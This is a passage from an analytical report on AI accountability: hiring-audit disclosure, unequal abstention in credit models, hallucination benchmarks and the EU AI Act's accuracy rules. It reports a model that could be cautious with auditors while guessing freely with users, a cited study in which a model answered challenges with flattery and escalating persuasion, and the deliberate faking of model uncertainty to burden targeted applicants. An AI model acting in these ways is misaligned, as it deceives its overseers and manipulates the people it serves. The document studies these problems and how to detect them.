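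There is good evidence that people skip disclosures. *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?* (Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen, 2014) tracked people shopping for software online and found that only one or two in every 1,000 opened the license agreement. Later research has also cast doubt on a famous case in which disclosure seemed to work. Los Angeles County began making restaurants display hygiene grades in 1998, and *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (Jin and Leslie, 2003) credited the grades with a 20% fall in hospital admissions for foodborne illness. *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) found the same apparent effect in nearby counties that had not changed their grading. A large salmonella outbreak had raised admissions across Southern California before the grades were introduced.

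Job applicants are in a worse position than diners, who can go to another restaurant. A woman who finds a ratio of 0.85 on a company's website can't tell from it how the software will score her own application. She can't compare it with other employers' ratios because most employers publish none, and she may need the job whatever the ratio is.

Disclosure can work even if ordinary people don't read it, as long as experts do. Researchers used New York's audits to expose weaknesses in the law, and the Comptroller's staff used them to check the department's work. Similarly, few patients read the published test results for medical devices, but outsiders can recalculate them. Experts need complete data, however, and New York's audits are scattered over company websites, so it took 155 students to search for those of 391 employers. Experts also need the skill to spot a bad audit, which the department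 mostly lacked.

A firm may also improve a tool before publishing its results, out of embarrassment or because the audit revealed something it hadn't known. This could happen even if nobody read the website. New York's data can't confirm it, because an employer whose ratio rises may have improved the tool, chosen a different sample or stopped publishing the worst results.

### Whether disclosure needs a limit behind it

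*Against AI Half Measures* argues that audits and transparency are useful but insufficient, because they don't require a company to stop doing what they reveal, and that lawmakers therefore need to add enforceable limits. This criticism would apply to Local Law 144 even if every employer published its audit and every applicant read it, since an employer that publishes a ratio of 0.40 has done everything the law requires.

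Since January 2026, Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI in ways that have a discriminatory effect and has required them to notify employees when they use it (Cunningham and Witt, 2026, *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions*). This limit isn't numerical, so a court or agency has to judge each case, but an employer can't satisfy it merely by publishing a bad result.

New York employers also face limits under general discrimination law, which gives them a reason to withhold bad audits. Adding a firm limit to Local Law 144 would strengthen that reason, much as carmakers' fuel figures became less accurate once taxes and a legal limit depended on them. A limit would work only if employers could not choose whether to be audited.

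That choice is a flaw in how the law was drafted, not in disclosure itself. The city could require every employer that scores applicants with software to file an audit in a public register, even if a manager makes the final decision. Connecticut's new law, which takes effect in October 2027, comes closer to this coverage. According to Cunningham and Witt, it applies when a tool's output is a substantial factor in a decision, though it requires only notices and no bias audit. The city could also require separate ratios for each job, calculated at the cut-off the employer uses, with confidence intervals.

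Under any disclosure rule, applicants would still have little power to act on what they read, and an employer could still publish a poor ratio and keep using the tool. Regulators could use a complete register to find the tools with the lowest ratios, but unless a law attached consequences to a low ratio, they could do little more than ask the employer to explain it.

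## Credit decisions in which the model abstains

When a medical tool abstains on an X-ray, a doctor can usually read it instead. A loan applicant has to wait for a loan officer when a credit model abstains, and she may lose the car or house she wanted to buy in the meantime. Abstention can lower the lender's error rate, but much of the harm from the delay falls on the applicant. If the model's predictions are less certain for some groups of people, applicants in those groups will face these delays more often.

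### Two groups of applicants

Suppose 1,000 people from each of two groups apply for loans. The model learned from many past accounts in the first group and few in the second, so it is less sure about the second. The lender sends every case below a single confidence level to a loan officer, which means 5% of the first group and 20% of the second. The error counts are invented:

| | First group | Second group |
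|---|---|---|
| Errors if the model decides every case | 60 of 1,000 (6.0%) | 120 of 1,000 (12.0%) |
| Applicants sent to a loan officer | 50 | 200 |
| Errors the model would have made on them | 20 | 70 |
| Errors among the cases it still decides | 40 of 950 (4.2%) | 50 of 800 (6.3%) |
| All errors, if the officer is right on 80% of cases | 50 | 90 |
| All errors, if the officer is right on 60% of cases | 60 | 130 |

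Among the decided cases, the error rate falls in both groups and the gap between them shrinks from six percentage points to two. But people in the second group are four times as likely to face a delay. Had the model not abstained, it would have given 130 of them the right answer immediately, compared with 30 people in the first group. A regulator who saw only the error rates would conclude that abstention had made the lender more accurate and fairer.

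The delay may not even get them better decisions. If the officer is right on only 60% of cases, the first group ends up with as many errors as before and the second with ten more. If three in ten people give up while waiting, 15 applicants from the first group and 60 from the second leave without a loan, though the lender has refused none of them.

### Gaps in accuracy

The first research on unequal abstention studied accuracy rather than delay. In *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) tested models on five collections of photographs, X-rays and text in which a misleading clue usually points to the right answer. For example, patients with fluid around a lung often have a chest tube, so a model can learn to look for the tube. It then misses the fluid in patients without a tube, some of whom doctors have not yet diagnosed.

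As the models declined more cases, average accuracy rose on all five datasets, but accuracy for the lowest-scoring group rose little or fell. In a test on pairs of sentences, declining half the cases raised that group's accuracy from 65% to 75%, while the next-lowest group's rose from 77% to 95%. In a test on hair color in photographs, the lowest-scoring group's accuracy fell because the model was most often wrong about that group when it was most confident.

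Jones and colleagues explain this using the margin, which is the model's confidence when it is right and minus its confidence when it is wrong. Abstention removes the cases with margins near zero. If each group's margins follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and the model declines every case with a margin between −1 and 1, the results are:

| Accuracy when the model decides every case | Accuracy on the cases it still decides | Coverage |
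|---|---|---|
| 84% | 96% | 52% |
| 58% | 65% | 33% |
| 42% | 35% | 33% |

The group with the highest initial accuracy gains the most, and the group below 50% loses. In the loan example, the gap narrowed because the model had low confidence on most of the cases it would have gotten wrong in the second group. If it had had high confidence on those cases, the gap could have widened.

None of the five collections concerned credit. *Beyond Aggregate Calibration* (2026) found that, in a sample of consumer loans, filtering out the model's least confident predictions removed actual defaulters at different rates across income levels. *FairlyUncertain* (2024) compared methods that let models decline up to a quarter of cases, and found that abstention reduced errors but did not make outcomes more even between demographic groups. Methods that did not abstain had the best results on five of six fairness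 measures.

Researchers have proposed several remedies. Jones and colleagues trained models to be about equally accurate for every group before any abstention, and abstention then helped all the groups. Their method requires knowing the group of each person in the training data. Schreuder and Chzhen (2021), in *Classification with abstention but without disparities*, adjust an existing model's decisions to satisfy limits on both unfairness and abstention. Lenders, Pugnana and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable and Fair Mechanisms for Abstaining Classifiers*, have the model decline predictions that look unfair as well as uncertain ones. *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026) addresses the problem that small subgroups trigger the most abstentions because there is little data on them. Its method uses evidence from the broader groups that contain them, and abstains only where the data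 rule out every consistent prediction.

If the lender in the loan example had to make the abstention rates equal, it could send 125 people from each group to the officer. That would delay 75 people in the first group whose cases were fairly clear, and leave 75 doubtful cases in the second group to the model. Better data on the second group would help without this trade-off, but to get it the lender would have to make more loans to people it is unsure about.

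### Withholding a prediction or flagging it

*Unequal Uncertainty* (Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways to handle an uncertain prediction under UK law. In selective abstention, the loan officer decides without seeing the prediction. In selective friction, the officer sees it with a yellow flag warning that it is uncertain.

They measure uncertainty by entropy. If *p* is the probability that the applicant will repay, the entropy is

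> H = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂ (1 − *p*)

which is 0 when the model is certain and 1 when *p* is 50%. A threshold of 0.9 would catch everyone with a probability between about 32% and 68%. This works in their simplified model, which approves anyone more likely than not to repay, but it suits few real lenders. The bank that needed 40 good accounts for each bad one should refuse anyone with more than a 2.4% chance of default. For that bank, an applicant with a 50% chance is an easy refusal, and the close calls are near 2.4%, where entropy is low. A lender would do better to flag the cases closest to its own cut-off.

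The Equality Act 2010 prohibits direct and indirect discrimination. Direct discrimination means treating someone worse because of a protected characteristic such as race or sex. Sargeant and colleagues think a confidence threshold is unlikely to be direct discrimination, since uncertainty depends on many things besides group membership. Indirect discrimination means applying a neutral rule that puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage, unless the rule is a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim.

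If the second group in the loan example were an ethnic minority, its members could argue that the threshold sends them four times as often into a slower process that depends more on the individual officer. The lender could reply that abstention is meant to prevent wrong decisions, but it would need evidence that it does. Total errors fall from 180 to 140 if the officer is right on 80% of cases, but they rise to 190 if the officer is right on 60%, and the defense then fails. Even a lender with good officers would have to explain why it did not choose a less discriminatory option, such as recalibrating the model, setting separate thresholds for each group or using flags.

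Sargeant and colleagues consider flags legally safer because every applicant goes through the same process and the officer loses no information. They believe theirs is the first detailed analysis of this question under UK law, so it is uncertain whether courts would agree. They also describe how flags can go wrong:

| Flagged prediction | Officer's decision | Danger |
|---|---|---|
| Will default | Refuse | The officer ignores the flag and follows a prediction based on thin or biased data |
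| Will repay | Refuse | The officer treats the flag as a reason to refuse, or acts on prejudice |
| Will repay | Approve | The officer ignores the flag, and the borrower later defaults |
| Will default | Approve | The officer favors applicants who are already well off |

Sargeant and colleagues worry most about the second row, because the applicant would have gotten the loan if the model had decided alone. In principle, officers could help people with thin credit histories by overriding bad predictions, as in the last row. But the paper cites research in which most overrides were either no better than random or favored people who already had an advantage.

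Their other example is a judge who sees a prediction of whether an offender will commit another crime. Models may be less sure about women and racial minorities, who are underrepresented in the training data. If judges see predictions only for some offenders, sentences could become less consistent. The case against abstention is weaker here than in lending, because judges normally decide without software, while a lender that uses a model for most applicants decides without one only in exceptional cases.

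In *State v. Loomis*, Wisconsin's Supreme Court let judges use risk scores from a program called COMPAS, but required each report to include five written warnings. Sargeant and colleagues doubt that the warnings make judges more skeptical, because judges have little ability to evaluate the program and the score influences them once they have seen it.

British public bodies also have a duty to look for bias. In the *Bridges* case, the Court of Appeal held that South Wales Police had breached this duty by not investigating whether their face recognition software was biased, even though nobody had proved it was. Private lenders have no equivalent duty, so an applicant would have to discover an unequal abstention rate herself.

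Sargeant and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has shown flags lead to better decisions than abstention. Some experiments suggest the opposite. In the Serengeti study by Bondi and colleagues, people judged best when told only that the model had declined. In *Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact*, Cresswell, Kumar and colleagues (2024) showed people sets of possible answers, which were larger when the model was less sure. The sets led to unequal results across groups. Adjusting them to contain the right answer equally often for every group made the inequality worse, while making them equally large for every group reduced it. These findings are a reason to test a warning on loan officers before a law requires it, although neither study involved lending decisions.

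Lenders could also use flags to get around data protection law. Since the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, UK lenders may generally fully automate credit decisions if they tell applicants and let them contest the result or ask for human intervention. These safeguards do not apply if a person is meaningfully involved in the decision. A lender could therefore employ an officer who accepts every prediction, flagged or not, and claim the exemption. Sargeant and colleagues recommend recording each prediction's uncertainty, whether the officer agreed with it, and why. An auditor could then check whether the officer ever disagreed with the model on flagged cases.

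### False claims of uncertainty

So far the model's uncertainty has been real, but it can also be faked. *Confidential Guardian* (Rabanser, Shamsabadi et al., 2025) describes a lender that wants to avoid certain applicants without a record of refusing them. The lender could alter its model to report low confidence about them, then send them into a review so burdensome that many give up. Regulators would see few refusals, and an accuracy test would not detect the change because the model's predictions would still be correct.

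The researchers showed that this is feasible by lowering a credit model's confidence for about 2% of applicants, defined by age, credit score and the purpose of the loan. Overall accuracy was 91.7% before the change and 91.8% after it. An accuracy threshold would not have detected the change, even if it had been set for the targeted group alone, because accuracy for that group was 94% both before and after.

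The deception does damage the model's calibration. If a model reports 60% confidence and turns out to be right 94% of the time, it is underconfident. The proposed check looks for such gaps without making the lender reveal its model:

1. The lender makes a cryptographic commitment to the model, which works like a sealed envelope. It hides the model but prevents the lender from swapping it later.
2. An auditor supplies reference cases with known outcomes.
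3. The lender runs the model on them and produces a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces the auditor that the results came from the committed model without revealing how it works.
4. The protocol measures the calibration gap in each range of stated confidence.
5. The auditor learns only whether every gap is below a published limit.

Virginia's police had to rely on a vendor's word that their face recognition software was the approved version. In lending, a proof like this could replace that kind of assurance, as long as the lender also had to prove that it used the committed model on real applicants.

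On the credit data, the manipulation raised average calibration error from 0.9 to 2.9 percentage points, and the error reached 11 points in the confidence range where the manipulation had placed the targeted applicants. The check therefore needs a limit for each range, because an average over all applicants understates the error in the affected range. It must also penalize models that are too cautious, which the Basel backtest for banks' trading losses does not do. The proof took 0.42 seconds per case on a laptop, or seven minutes for 1,000 applicants. For a larger model that estimates age from photographs, it took 333 seconds per case, so 1,000 cases would take nearly four days.

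The reference cases must include enough of the people the lender has targeted. A random sample of 1,000 applicants from the credit data would contain only about 22 such people. Rabanser and colleagues found that detection became less reliable as they removed these cases. If a lender has long avoided a group, its records contain few outcomes for that group, so the auditor would need data from other lenders.

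A failed check doesn't prove dishonesty, since models often become miscalibrated by accident. Rabanser and colleagues treat a failure as a reason to investigate. A pass doesn't mean that the burden is fair, either. The model in the loan example could be perfectly calibrated for both groups and still send four times as many people from the second group to a loan officer, because it really does have less information about them. The check also covers only the model, so it would miss a lender that doesn't manipulate the scores but tells its officers to work slowly on some applications.

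### What American lenders must tell applicants

In the United States, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's (CFPB) Regulation B requires lenders to notify applicants when they take "adverse action", such as refusing a loan. According to the CFPB's *§ 1002.9 Notifications*, a consumer must receive the notice in writing within 30 days of completing the application. The notice must give the specific main reasons for the refusal or explain how to request them.

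A lender cannot just tell an applicant that her score was too low or that she did not meet its internal standards. By the same logic, "our model was uncertain" would presumably be too vague. But the lender doesn't have to explain how a factor counted against her, so "length of residence" is an acceptable reason.

The rules also cover a score that neither approves nor refuses an applicant, which the CFPB calls a "gray band". For the 200 people in the second group, the duties depend on how the review ends:

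| What happens after the model abstains | What the lender must tell the applicant |
|---|---|
| The officer approves the loan | The approval, within 30 days of a complete application |
| The officer refuses the loan | The refusal, with reasons from both the score and the officer's review |
| The lender needs more information from her | What is missing, the deadline, and that it will drop the application if she doesn't respond |
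| She misses the deadline | Nothing more |
| She expressly withdraws | Nothing, though the lender must keep a record |

The CFPB's official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*, still contained these gray-band and withdrawal rules in August 2026. If the refusal is based on a credit report, the Fair Credit Reporting Act also requires the lender to disclose any credit score it used and the agency that supplied the report. The lender must tell the applicant that she can get a free copy of the report within 60 days and dispute any errors.

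An applicant who is refused can therefore learn a good deal, while one who gives up during the review may learn nothing. Lenders have 30 days to decide once an application is complete, and the CFPB lets them choose what information they need. They must be reasonably diligent in collecting it, which limits deliberate delay. But notices don't have to mention that a model abstained, and the notice rules don't require lenders to count abstentions by group. A lender of the kind Rabanser and colleagues describe could follow every notice rule without giving its targets any reason for suspicion.

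Recent changes have weakened the protections around these notices. In May 2025 the CFPB withdrew two circulars on adverse action notices, one of them about decisions based on complex algorithms (CFPB, *Withdrawn Guidance*). The regulation they interpreted still applies. A 2026 rule change matters more for unequal abstention. Since July 21, Regulation B no longer includes the "effects test", which let people challenge a neutral lending practice because it harmed a protected group (Cooley, *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*). The test had been in the regulation since 1977, according to the National Consumer Law Center (NCLC).

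The National Fair Housing Alliance and others sued in May to overturn the change, Consumer Finance Monitor reports. Regulation B still prohibits deliberately slowing down applicants because of their race. But if the rule survives, applicants could no longer use the regulation to challenge a threshold that was set without discriminatory intent but sends 20% of one racial group and 5% of another to manual review. In the UK, the same figures could be the start of an indirect discrimination claim.

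## Tests that let language models say they do not know

A lender can choose the confidence level below which its credit model abstains. The language models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT instead learn during training when to answer and when to decline, and developers judge the results largely by test scores. If a test gives no credit for "I don't know", a model can't raise its score by giving that answer.

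In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) blame the persistence of hallucinations, which are plausible but false statements, on tests that score "I don't know" no better than a wrong answer. When they asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave a different wrong date in each of three attempts. Some wrong guesses arise from early training, in which a model learns to predict the next word in a huge body of text, because a model can't work out a person's birthday from general patterns in that text. The researchers calculate that if 20% of the birthdays in the text appear only once, a model fresh from this stage should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

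Later training could teach the model to admit that it doesn't know, but the usual scoring discourages this, because a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average and "I don't know" earns 0. Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten popular tests and found that nine gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, scores replies to real users' requests out of ten. Its instructions suggest a 3 or 4 for a reply that doesn't help the user and a 5 or 6 for a fair reply with some factual errors, so a false answer could beat "I don't know".

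### Scoring with a confidence target

Their remedy is to state a confidence target, *t*, in the instructions for each question. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs *t*/(1 − *t*) points. If an answer has probability *p* of being right, its average score is

> *p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*) = (*p* − *t*)/(1 − *t*)

which is above zero only when *p* is greater than *t*. With a target of 75%, the penalty is 0.75/0.25, or 3 points. (The 2025 paper prints a penalty of 2 for this example, but its own formula gives 3.)

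| Chance that the answer is right | Average score if only right answers count | Average score with a penalty of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.10 | −2.60 |
| 50% | 0.50 | −1.00 |
| 75% | 0.75 | 0 |
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.60 |

This is Chow's rule with *d* equal to 1 − *t*. School exams, including earlier versions of the American SAT, have also penalized wrong answers and told students how the marking worked. Researchers who penalized language models mostly did not state the penalty in the question, so the model could not adjust to it. Kalai and colleagues want the penalty stated, and they want to change the popular tests instead of adding new ones for hallucination, because developers would still care most about their scores on the popular ones.

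### Overconfident models

A model can follow such instructions only if it can estimate how likely it is to be right. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) tried the scoring on four leading models of the time in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the journal version of the argument. They used SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. With penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero, so they would have scored higher by answering nothing. A negative score with a penalty of 3 means that fewer than 75% of a model's answers were right, although the instructions made answering worthwhile only above 75% confidence.

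The scoring revealed the models' overconfidence but did not eliminate it, though telling them about the penalty helped. With a penalty of 1, this disclosure raised GPT-5's score from 0.05 to 0.18 and Grok 4's from 0.02 to 0.22.

The researchers also tested a simple way to reduce hallucinations. The model answers each question twice, then judges whether its two answers agree, and abstains if they don't. These are the results before and after, without any mention of scoring in the question. The shares of wrong answers and abstentions follow from the published scores:

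| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer | Score with a penalty of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% → 61% | 28% → 9% | 1% → 30% | 0.43 → 0.52 |
| GPT-5 | 49% → 42% | 44% → 14% | 7% → 44% | 0.05 → 0.28 |
| Grok 4 | 49% → 36% | 47% → 15% | 4% → 49% | 0.02 → 0.21 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% → 34% | 30% → 20% | 33% → 46% | 0.07 → 0.14 |

GPT-5 gave 7 fewer right answers and 30 fewer wrong ones per 100 questions. A developer that advertises accuracy would see only the drop in right answers. This supports the claim that ordinary scoring discourages a useful fix, but it doesn't show how much of today's hallucination the scoring has caused. Developers can also choose a different headline score, so test designers are not solely responsible. Three of the four researchers work or have worked at OpenAI, which is one of those developers.

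### Users who want an answer

People may not like a chatbot that often declines to answer. The reply from Kalai and colleagues is that a good model should guess when the user wants a guess and abstain when errors are costly. They compared two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, first without mentioning the scoring and then with instructions to make a best guess:

| Model and instructions | Right | Wrong | No answer |
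|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, scoring not mentioned | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini, scoring not mentioned | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini, asked to guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |
| o4-mini, asked to guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |

An ordinary accuracy ranking would put o4-mini first, although it gave nearly four times as many wrong answers as GPT-5-mini. Once both models knew that they should guess, GPT-5-mini was slightly more accurate. Its caution had hidden some of what it could get right. (Abstention rates also depend on the test run. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary for general readers, gives 52% for GPT-5-mini's "thinking" version on the same questions.)

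But users rarely tell a chatbot how sure it should be before it answers, as Kalai and colleagues acknowledge, so the developer has to choose a default. Changing the tests would not alter customers' preferences, and a developer that sets a high default may still lose customers to a rival whose chatbot always answers.

Choosing *t* is a value judgment, like choosing *d* in Chow's rule. Kalai and colleagues contrast the harm from a made-up acronym with that from a made-up elevator weight limit. They argue that stating any penalty makes the test fair, even if the number is arbitrary, and that testing at several targets shows whether a model adapts. That works for comparing models, but they don't try to find the correct penalty, so a regulator deciding how cautious a medical chatbot should be would still have to pick a number or let the developer pick one.

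### Results in late 2026

The company Artificial Analysis runs a test called AA-Omniscience, with factual questions in fields such as law, health and software engineering. A model gains a point for a right answer, loses one for a wrong answer and gets nothing for declining, which corresponds to a confidence target of 50%. Scores run from −100 to 100. *AA-Omniscience* (2025) reports that when the test began in November 2025, all but three models were more likely to give a wrong answer than a right one. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview led a later Artificial Analysis ranking with a score of 33.

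The current leader, Claude Fable 5.2, scores 67 and answers 79% of the questions correctly, according to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. The difference between those figures is the share it gets wrong, about 12%. It declines or only partly answers the other 9% or so. The improvement is larger than the scores suggest, because Artificial Analysis removed the easiest questions in October 2026.

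Language models have improved faster at answering questions correctly than at saying when they don't know the answer. Artificial Analysis also publishes a "hallucination rate", the share of wrong answers among all the questions a model did not get right. According to The Decoder, Gemini 3 Pro's rate was 88% in late 2025, the same as its predecessor's, even though it answered more questions correctly. Claude Fable 5.2's rate works out at about 57%, so it still gives a wrong answer to more than half of the questions it doesn't get right.

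Two versions of Gemini 4 have the lowest hallucination rate, 4%, followed by the tiny model LFM3-1.7B at 8%. A model that declined every question would score 0%, so a useless model can have a low hallucination rate, just as it can have good calibration.

Which model looks best depends on the penalty. This table compares Claude Fable 5.2's results with those of an invented, more cautious model that gets 60% right and 2% wrong:

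| Penalty for a wrong answer | Confidence target | Claude Fable 5.2 | Cautious model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 79 | 60 |
| 1 | 50% | 67 | 58 |
| 3 | 75% | 43 | 54 |
| 9 | 90% | −29 | 42 |

Claude Fable 5.2 might have declined more questions if its instructions had mentioned a higher penalty, so the last two rows don't show how it would do on a test designed around those penalties.

There is less recent evidence on the confidence that models state outright. Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test across many subjects, also measures calibration. In mid-2025 most models had calibration errors above 70 percentage points, but every model then scored below 30% on the test, and current models are much better. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) asked models how confident they were in an answer, presenting it either as the model's own reply or as part of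 the user's message, and found that they were overconfident in answers presented as their own. An auditor comparing stated confidence across models would therefore have to present the answers in the same way each time.

### What readers infer

A well-calibrated model helps users only if they can tell when it is unsure. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 301 people in the United States. Participants read a question and a model's explanation of its answer, then estimated the chance that the answer was right. They did not see the model's internal confidence, which the researchers calculated from the probabilities the model assigned to possible answers.

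In a random pair of one right and one wrong answer, the models' internal confidence was higher for the right one about 75% to 78% of the time, depending on the model. Readers' estimates were higher for the right one only about 59% to 60% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Readers also greatly overestimated how often the models were right on multiple-choice questions. The models were older (GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a version of GPT-4o), so the exact figures may not hold today.

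In a second experiment, the researchers had the models begin their explanations with "I am sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am not sure", and varied how long the explanations were. Readers responded sensibly to the wording, but they also trusted longer explanations more, even though the extra text did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones.

In a simulation, matching the wording to the models' internal confidence narrowed the gap between what the models knew and what readers inferred. The researchers selected ratings from the second experiment in which the wording happened to match, using cut-offs they had adjusted to the data. They did not show matched explanations to a new group of people, so a live test could narrow the gap less.

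Better estimates did not lead to better decisions. When participants chose their own multiple-choice answers, they agreed with the model 82% of the time. When they overruled it, they were right 33% of the time, while the model had been right in 39% of those cases. Matched wording did not improve their results. Steyvers and colleagues explain that the participants lacked the knowledge to correct a doubtful answer. Outside a laboratory, someone who reads "I am not sure" can look the answer up or ask an expert, and the experiment did not measure that benefit.

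### Accuracy and persuasion

*Beyond Accuracy* (Li, Yi and Chen, 2025) argues that regulators who concentrate on accuracy may make the remaining false answers more dangerous, a problem it calls the accuracy paradox. As a chatbot improves, users trust it more and check it less, so they are more likely to believe it when it is wrong. The paper also argues that pressure for accuracy leads developers to make answers sound more fluent and confident, which persuades users without making the answers any truer. It objects to treating accuracy as sufficient, not to accuracy itself.

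The paper makes a conceptual argument and has no experiment of its own, but it cites good evidence that style persuades people. In one study, GPT-4 was more persuasive than human debaters in 64.4% of cases when it could tailor its arguments to the other person. In another, the tone of an AI's replies changed people's choices. The length effect that Steyvers and colleagues found fits this too, as does a Harvard study described in Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026). When consultants in that study challenged a model's mistakes, it responded with flattery and other persuasive techniques, and its efforts to persuade them intensified as they objected more.

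None of these studies tested what happens when a regulator requires accuracy, and there are other explanations for the persuasive style. Steyvers and colleagues suspect that it comes from training models on people's preferences, because people tend to prefer long, detailed explanations. An accuracy test gives a developer little reason to make wrong answers more convincing, since wrong answers score nothing however well they are written. The exception is a test marked by another language model. Kalai and colleagues note that such markers sometimes accept long wrong answers.

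The argument about trust is stronger, but it concerns the harm from each false answer, not the total harm. Suppose a chatbot gets 200 of 1,000 answers wrong, and its users check half of all answers and catch the errors in those, so they believe 100 false answers. If a better version gets only 20 wrong, they will believe at most 20, even if they stop checking. Each remaining error would then be twice as likely to fool someone, as Li and colleagues fear, but the number of false answers they believe would still fall by at least 80%. The total could rise only if users had been catching more than 90% of the errors before. That might be true of a careful lawyer who used to look up every citation, but probably not of most chatbot users.

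### What a rule could require of a chatbot

An accuracy threshold made sense for IDx-DR because the software was meant to detect a known disease in a known group of patients. People ask a general chatbot about anything, so its error rate depends on which questions are used to test it. Gemini 3 Pro got about 28% of SimpleQA wrong and about 40% of an earlier version of AA-Omniscience. A developer could look for easier questions to meet a maximum error rate.

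Existing European law doesn't fill this gap. The accuracy article of the EU AI Act covers only high-risk uses. The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, gives people a right to have false personal data corrected, but Li and colleagues point out that this right depends on someone being able to find and fix the error. A chatbot composes each reply afresh, so when a Norwegian man asked ChatGPT about himself and it falsely said he had murdered his children, there may have been no stored record to correct.

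A rule could instead require what Kalai and colleagues call behavioral calibration, which means that a model answers only when it is at least as confident as its instructions demand. An auditor would ask the same questions at several confidence targets and check whether the share of right answers reached each target. For example, with 2,000 questions:

| Confidence target | Questions answered | Right answers | Share right (95% confidence interval) | Result |
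|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 1,200 | 960 | 80% (78% to 82%) | Pass |
| 90% | 900 | 774 | 86% (84% to 88%) | Fail |

The user or the developer chooses the target, so no single error rate has to fit every use. But a model could pass by answering only the easiest questions, so the developer would also have to publish the share of questions the model answered, here 60% and 45%. Separate results for health, law and other subjects would keep good scores in one subject from hiding bad scores in another.

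Developers could train a model on a test's questions if they knew them in advance, so the auditor should keep some secret. AA-Omniscience results show little sign of such training so far. In October 2026, 86 models scored almost the same on its public questions as on its private ones, with an average difference of 0.2 points.

A harder problem is that instructions about confidence targets reveal that the model is being tested. GPT-5-mini declined to answer 63% of questions under one set of instructions and 1.5% under another, so a model could be cautious with an auditor and guess freely with everyone else. The auditor should therefore ask some questions as ordinary users do, without mentioning a target. The developer could disclose the confidence level its chatbot is meant to apply when no target is given, and the auditor could check the answers against it.

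The rule should also cover how the chatbot expresses doubt. Li and colleagues think a standing notice like "ChatGPT can make mistakes" does more to limit the company's liability than to help users, because it is the same for every answer. A regulator could require wording that varies with the model's confidence and have the auditor repeat Steyvers and colleagues' experiment to see whether readers can tell reliable answers from doubtful ones.

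All of these checks need questions with known answers, so they would work poorly for a long biography that mixes 50 true statements with two false ones, or for advice on a matter of opinion. For contested topics, Li and colleagues propose that chatbots present several points of view and show where each comes from. An auditor could check whether the sources exist and support what the chatbot attributes to them, even when nobody can mark the answer right or wrong.

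## The EU AI Act and draft American laws

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires high-risk AI systems to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy" and maintain it throughout their lifecycle, but it sets no number. The provider, the company that develops a system and puts it on the market, decides what level is appropriate and declares the level the system reached. The Act thus combines a threshold with disclosure, but the company that has to meet the threshold also chooses it, much as American banks choose how much error to accept in their own credit models.

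High-risk systems fall into two groups. The first covers systems with listed uses in fields such as education, hiring, consumer credit and law enforcement. The second covers products, and safety components of products, that EU law already requires an outside body to check before sale, such as MRI scanners. Article 15 does not apply to a general chatbot unless someone makes it part of a high-risk system.

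### What providers must disclose

Providers must state the system's levels of accuracy, and the metrics used to measure them, in the instructions for use, which go to deployers (the businesses and public bodies that use the system). Article 13 also requires the instructions to describe any foreseeable circumstances that could affect the expected accuracy and, where appropriate, the system's performance for particular groups of people. For most of the listed uses, though not law enforcement or migration, providers must also file the instructions in a public EU database. Researchers should be able to find the declared figures there in one place, which they can't do with New York's hiring audits.

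Neither article mentions a confidence interval or a probability for each output. A provider could declare 95% accuracy without stating how many cases it had tested, and a deployer who wanted that number would have to ask for it.

Article 14 requires human oversight by people who can disregard a system's output or decide not to use it. The provider must account for their tendency to over-rely on machines when designing the system. The article doesn't require the system itself to withhold an answer. It is stricter about face recognition used to identify people at a distance, where nobody may act on a match until two competent people have separately confirmed it, although EU or national law can exempt the police and border authorities. Virginia's 98% rule had no such requirement for the officer who judged the candidates.

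### How the accuracy text changed

The wording of Article 15 passed through three main versions:

| | European Commission's proposal, April 2021 | European Parliament's amendments, June 2023 | Final law, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level required | Appropriate, in light of the system's intended purpose | The same, with state-of-the-art measures for the market segment | Appropriate |
| How to measure it | Nothing specific | A new AI Office would bring measurement experts together and publish non-binding guidance | The Commission must encourage benchmarks and measurement methods |
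| What to declare | Accuracy levels and metrics | The same, in clear language that does not mislead | Accuracy levels and metrics |
| Required number | None | None | None |

The final article drops the phrase about intended purpose, but Article 8 applies the same idea to all the high-risk requirements. Parliament's demand for clear language appears only in the recitals, the explanatory text at the start of the law, as a request rather than a duty. The only substantial addition was the paragraph on benchmarks. In *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?*, Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2026) are unsure whether anyone is developing these benchmarks.

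### Standards and dates

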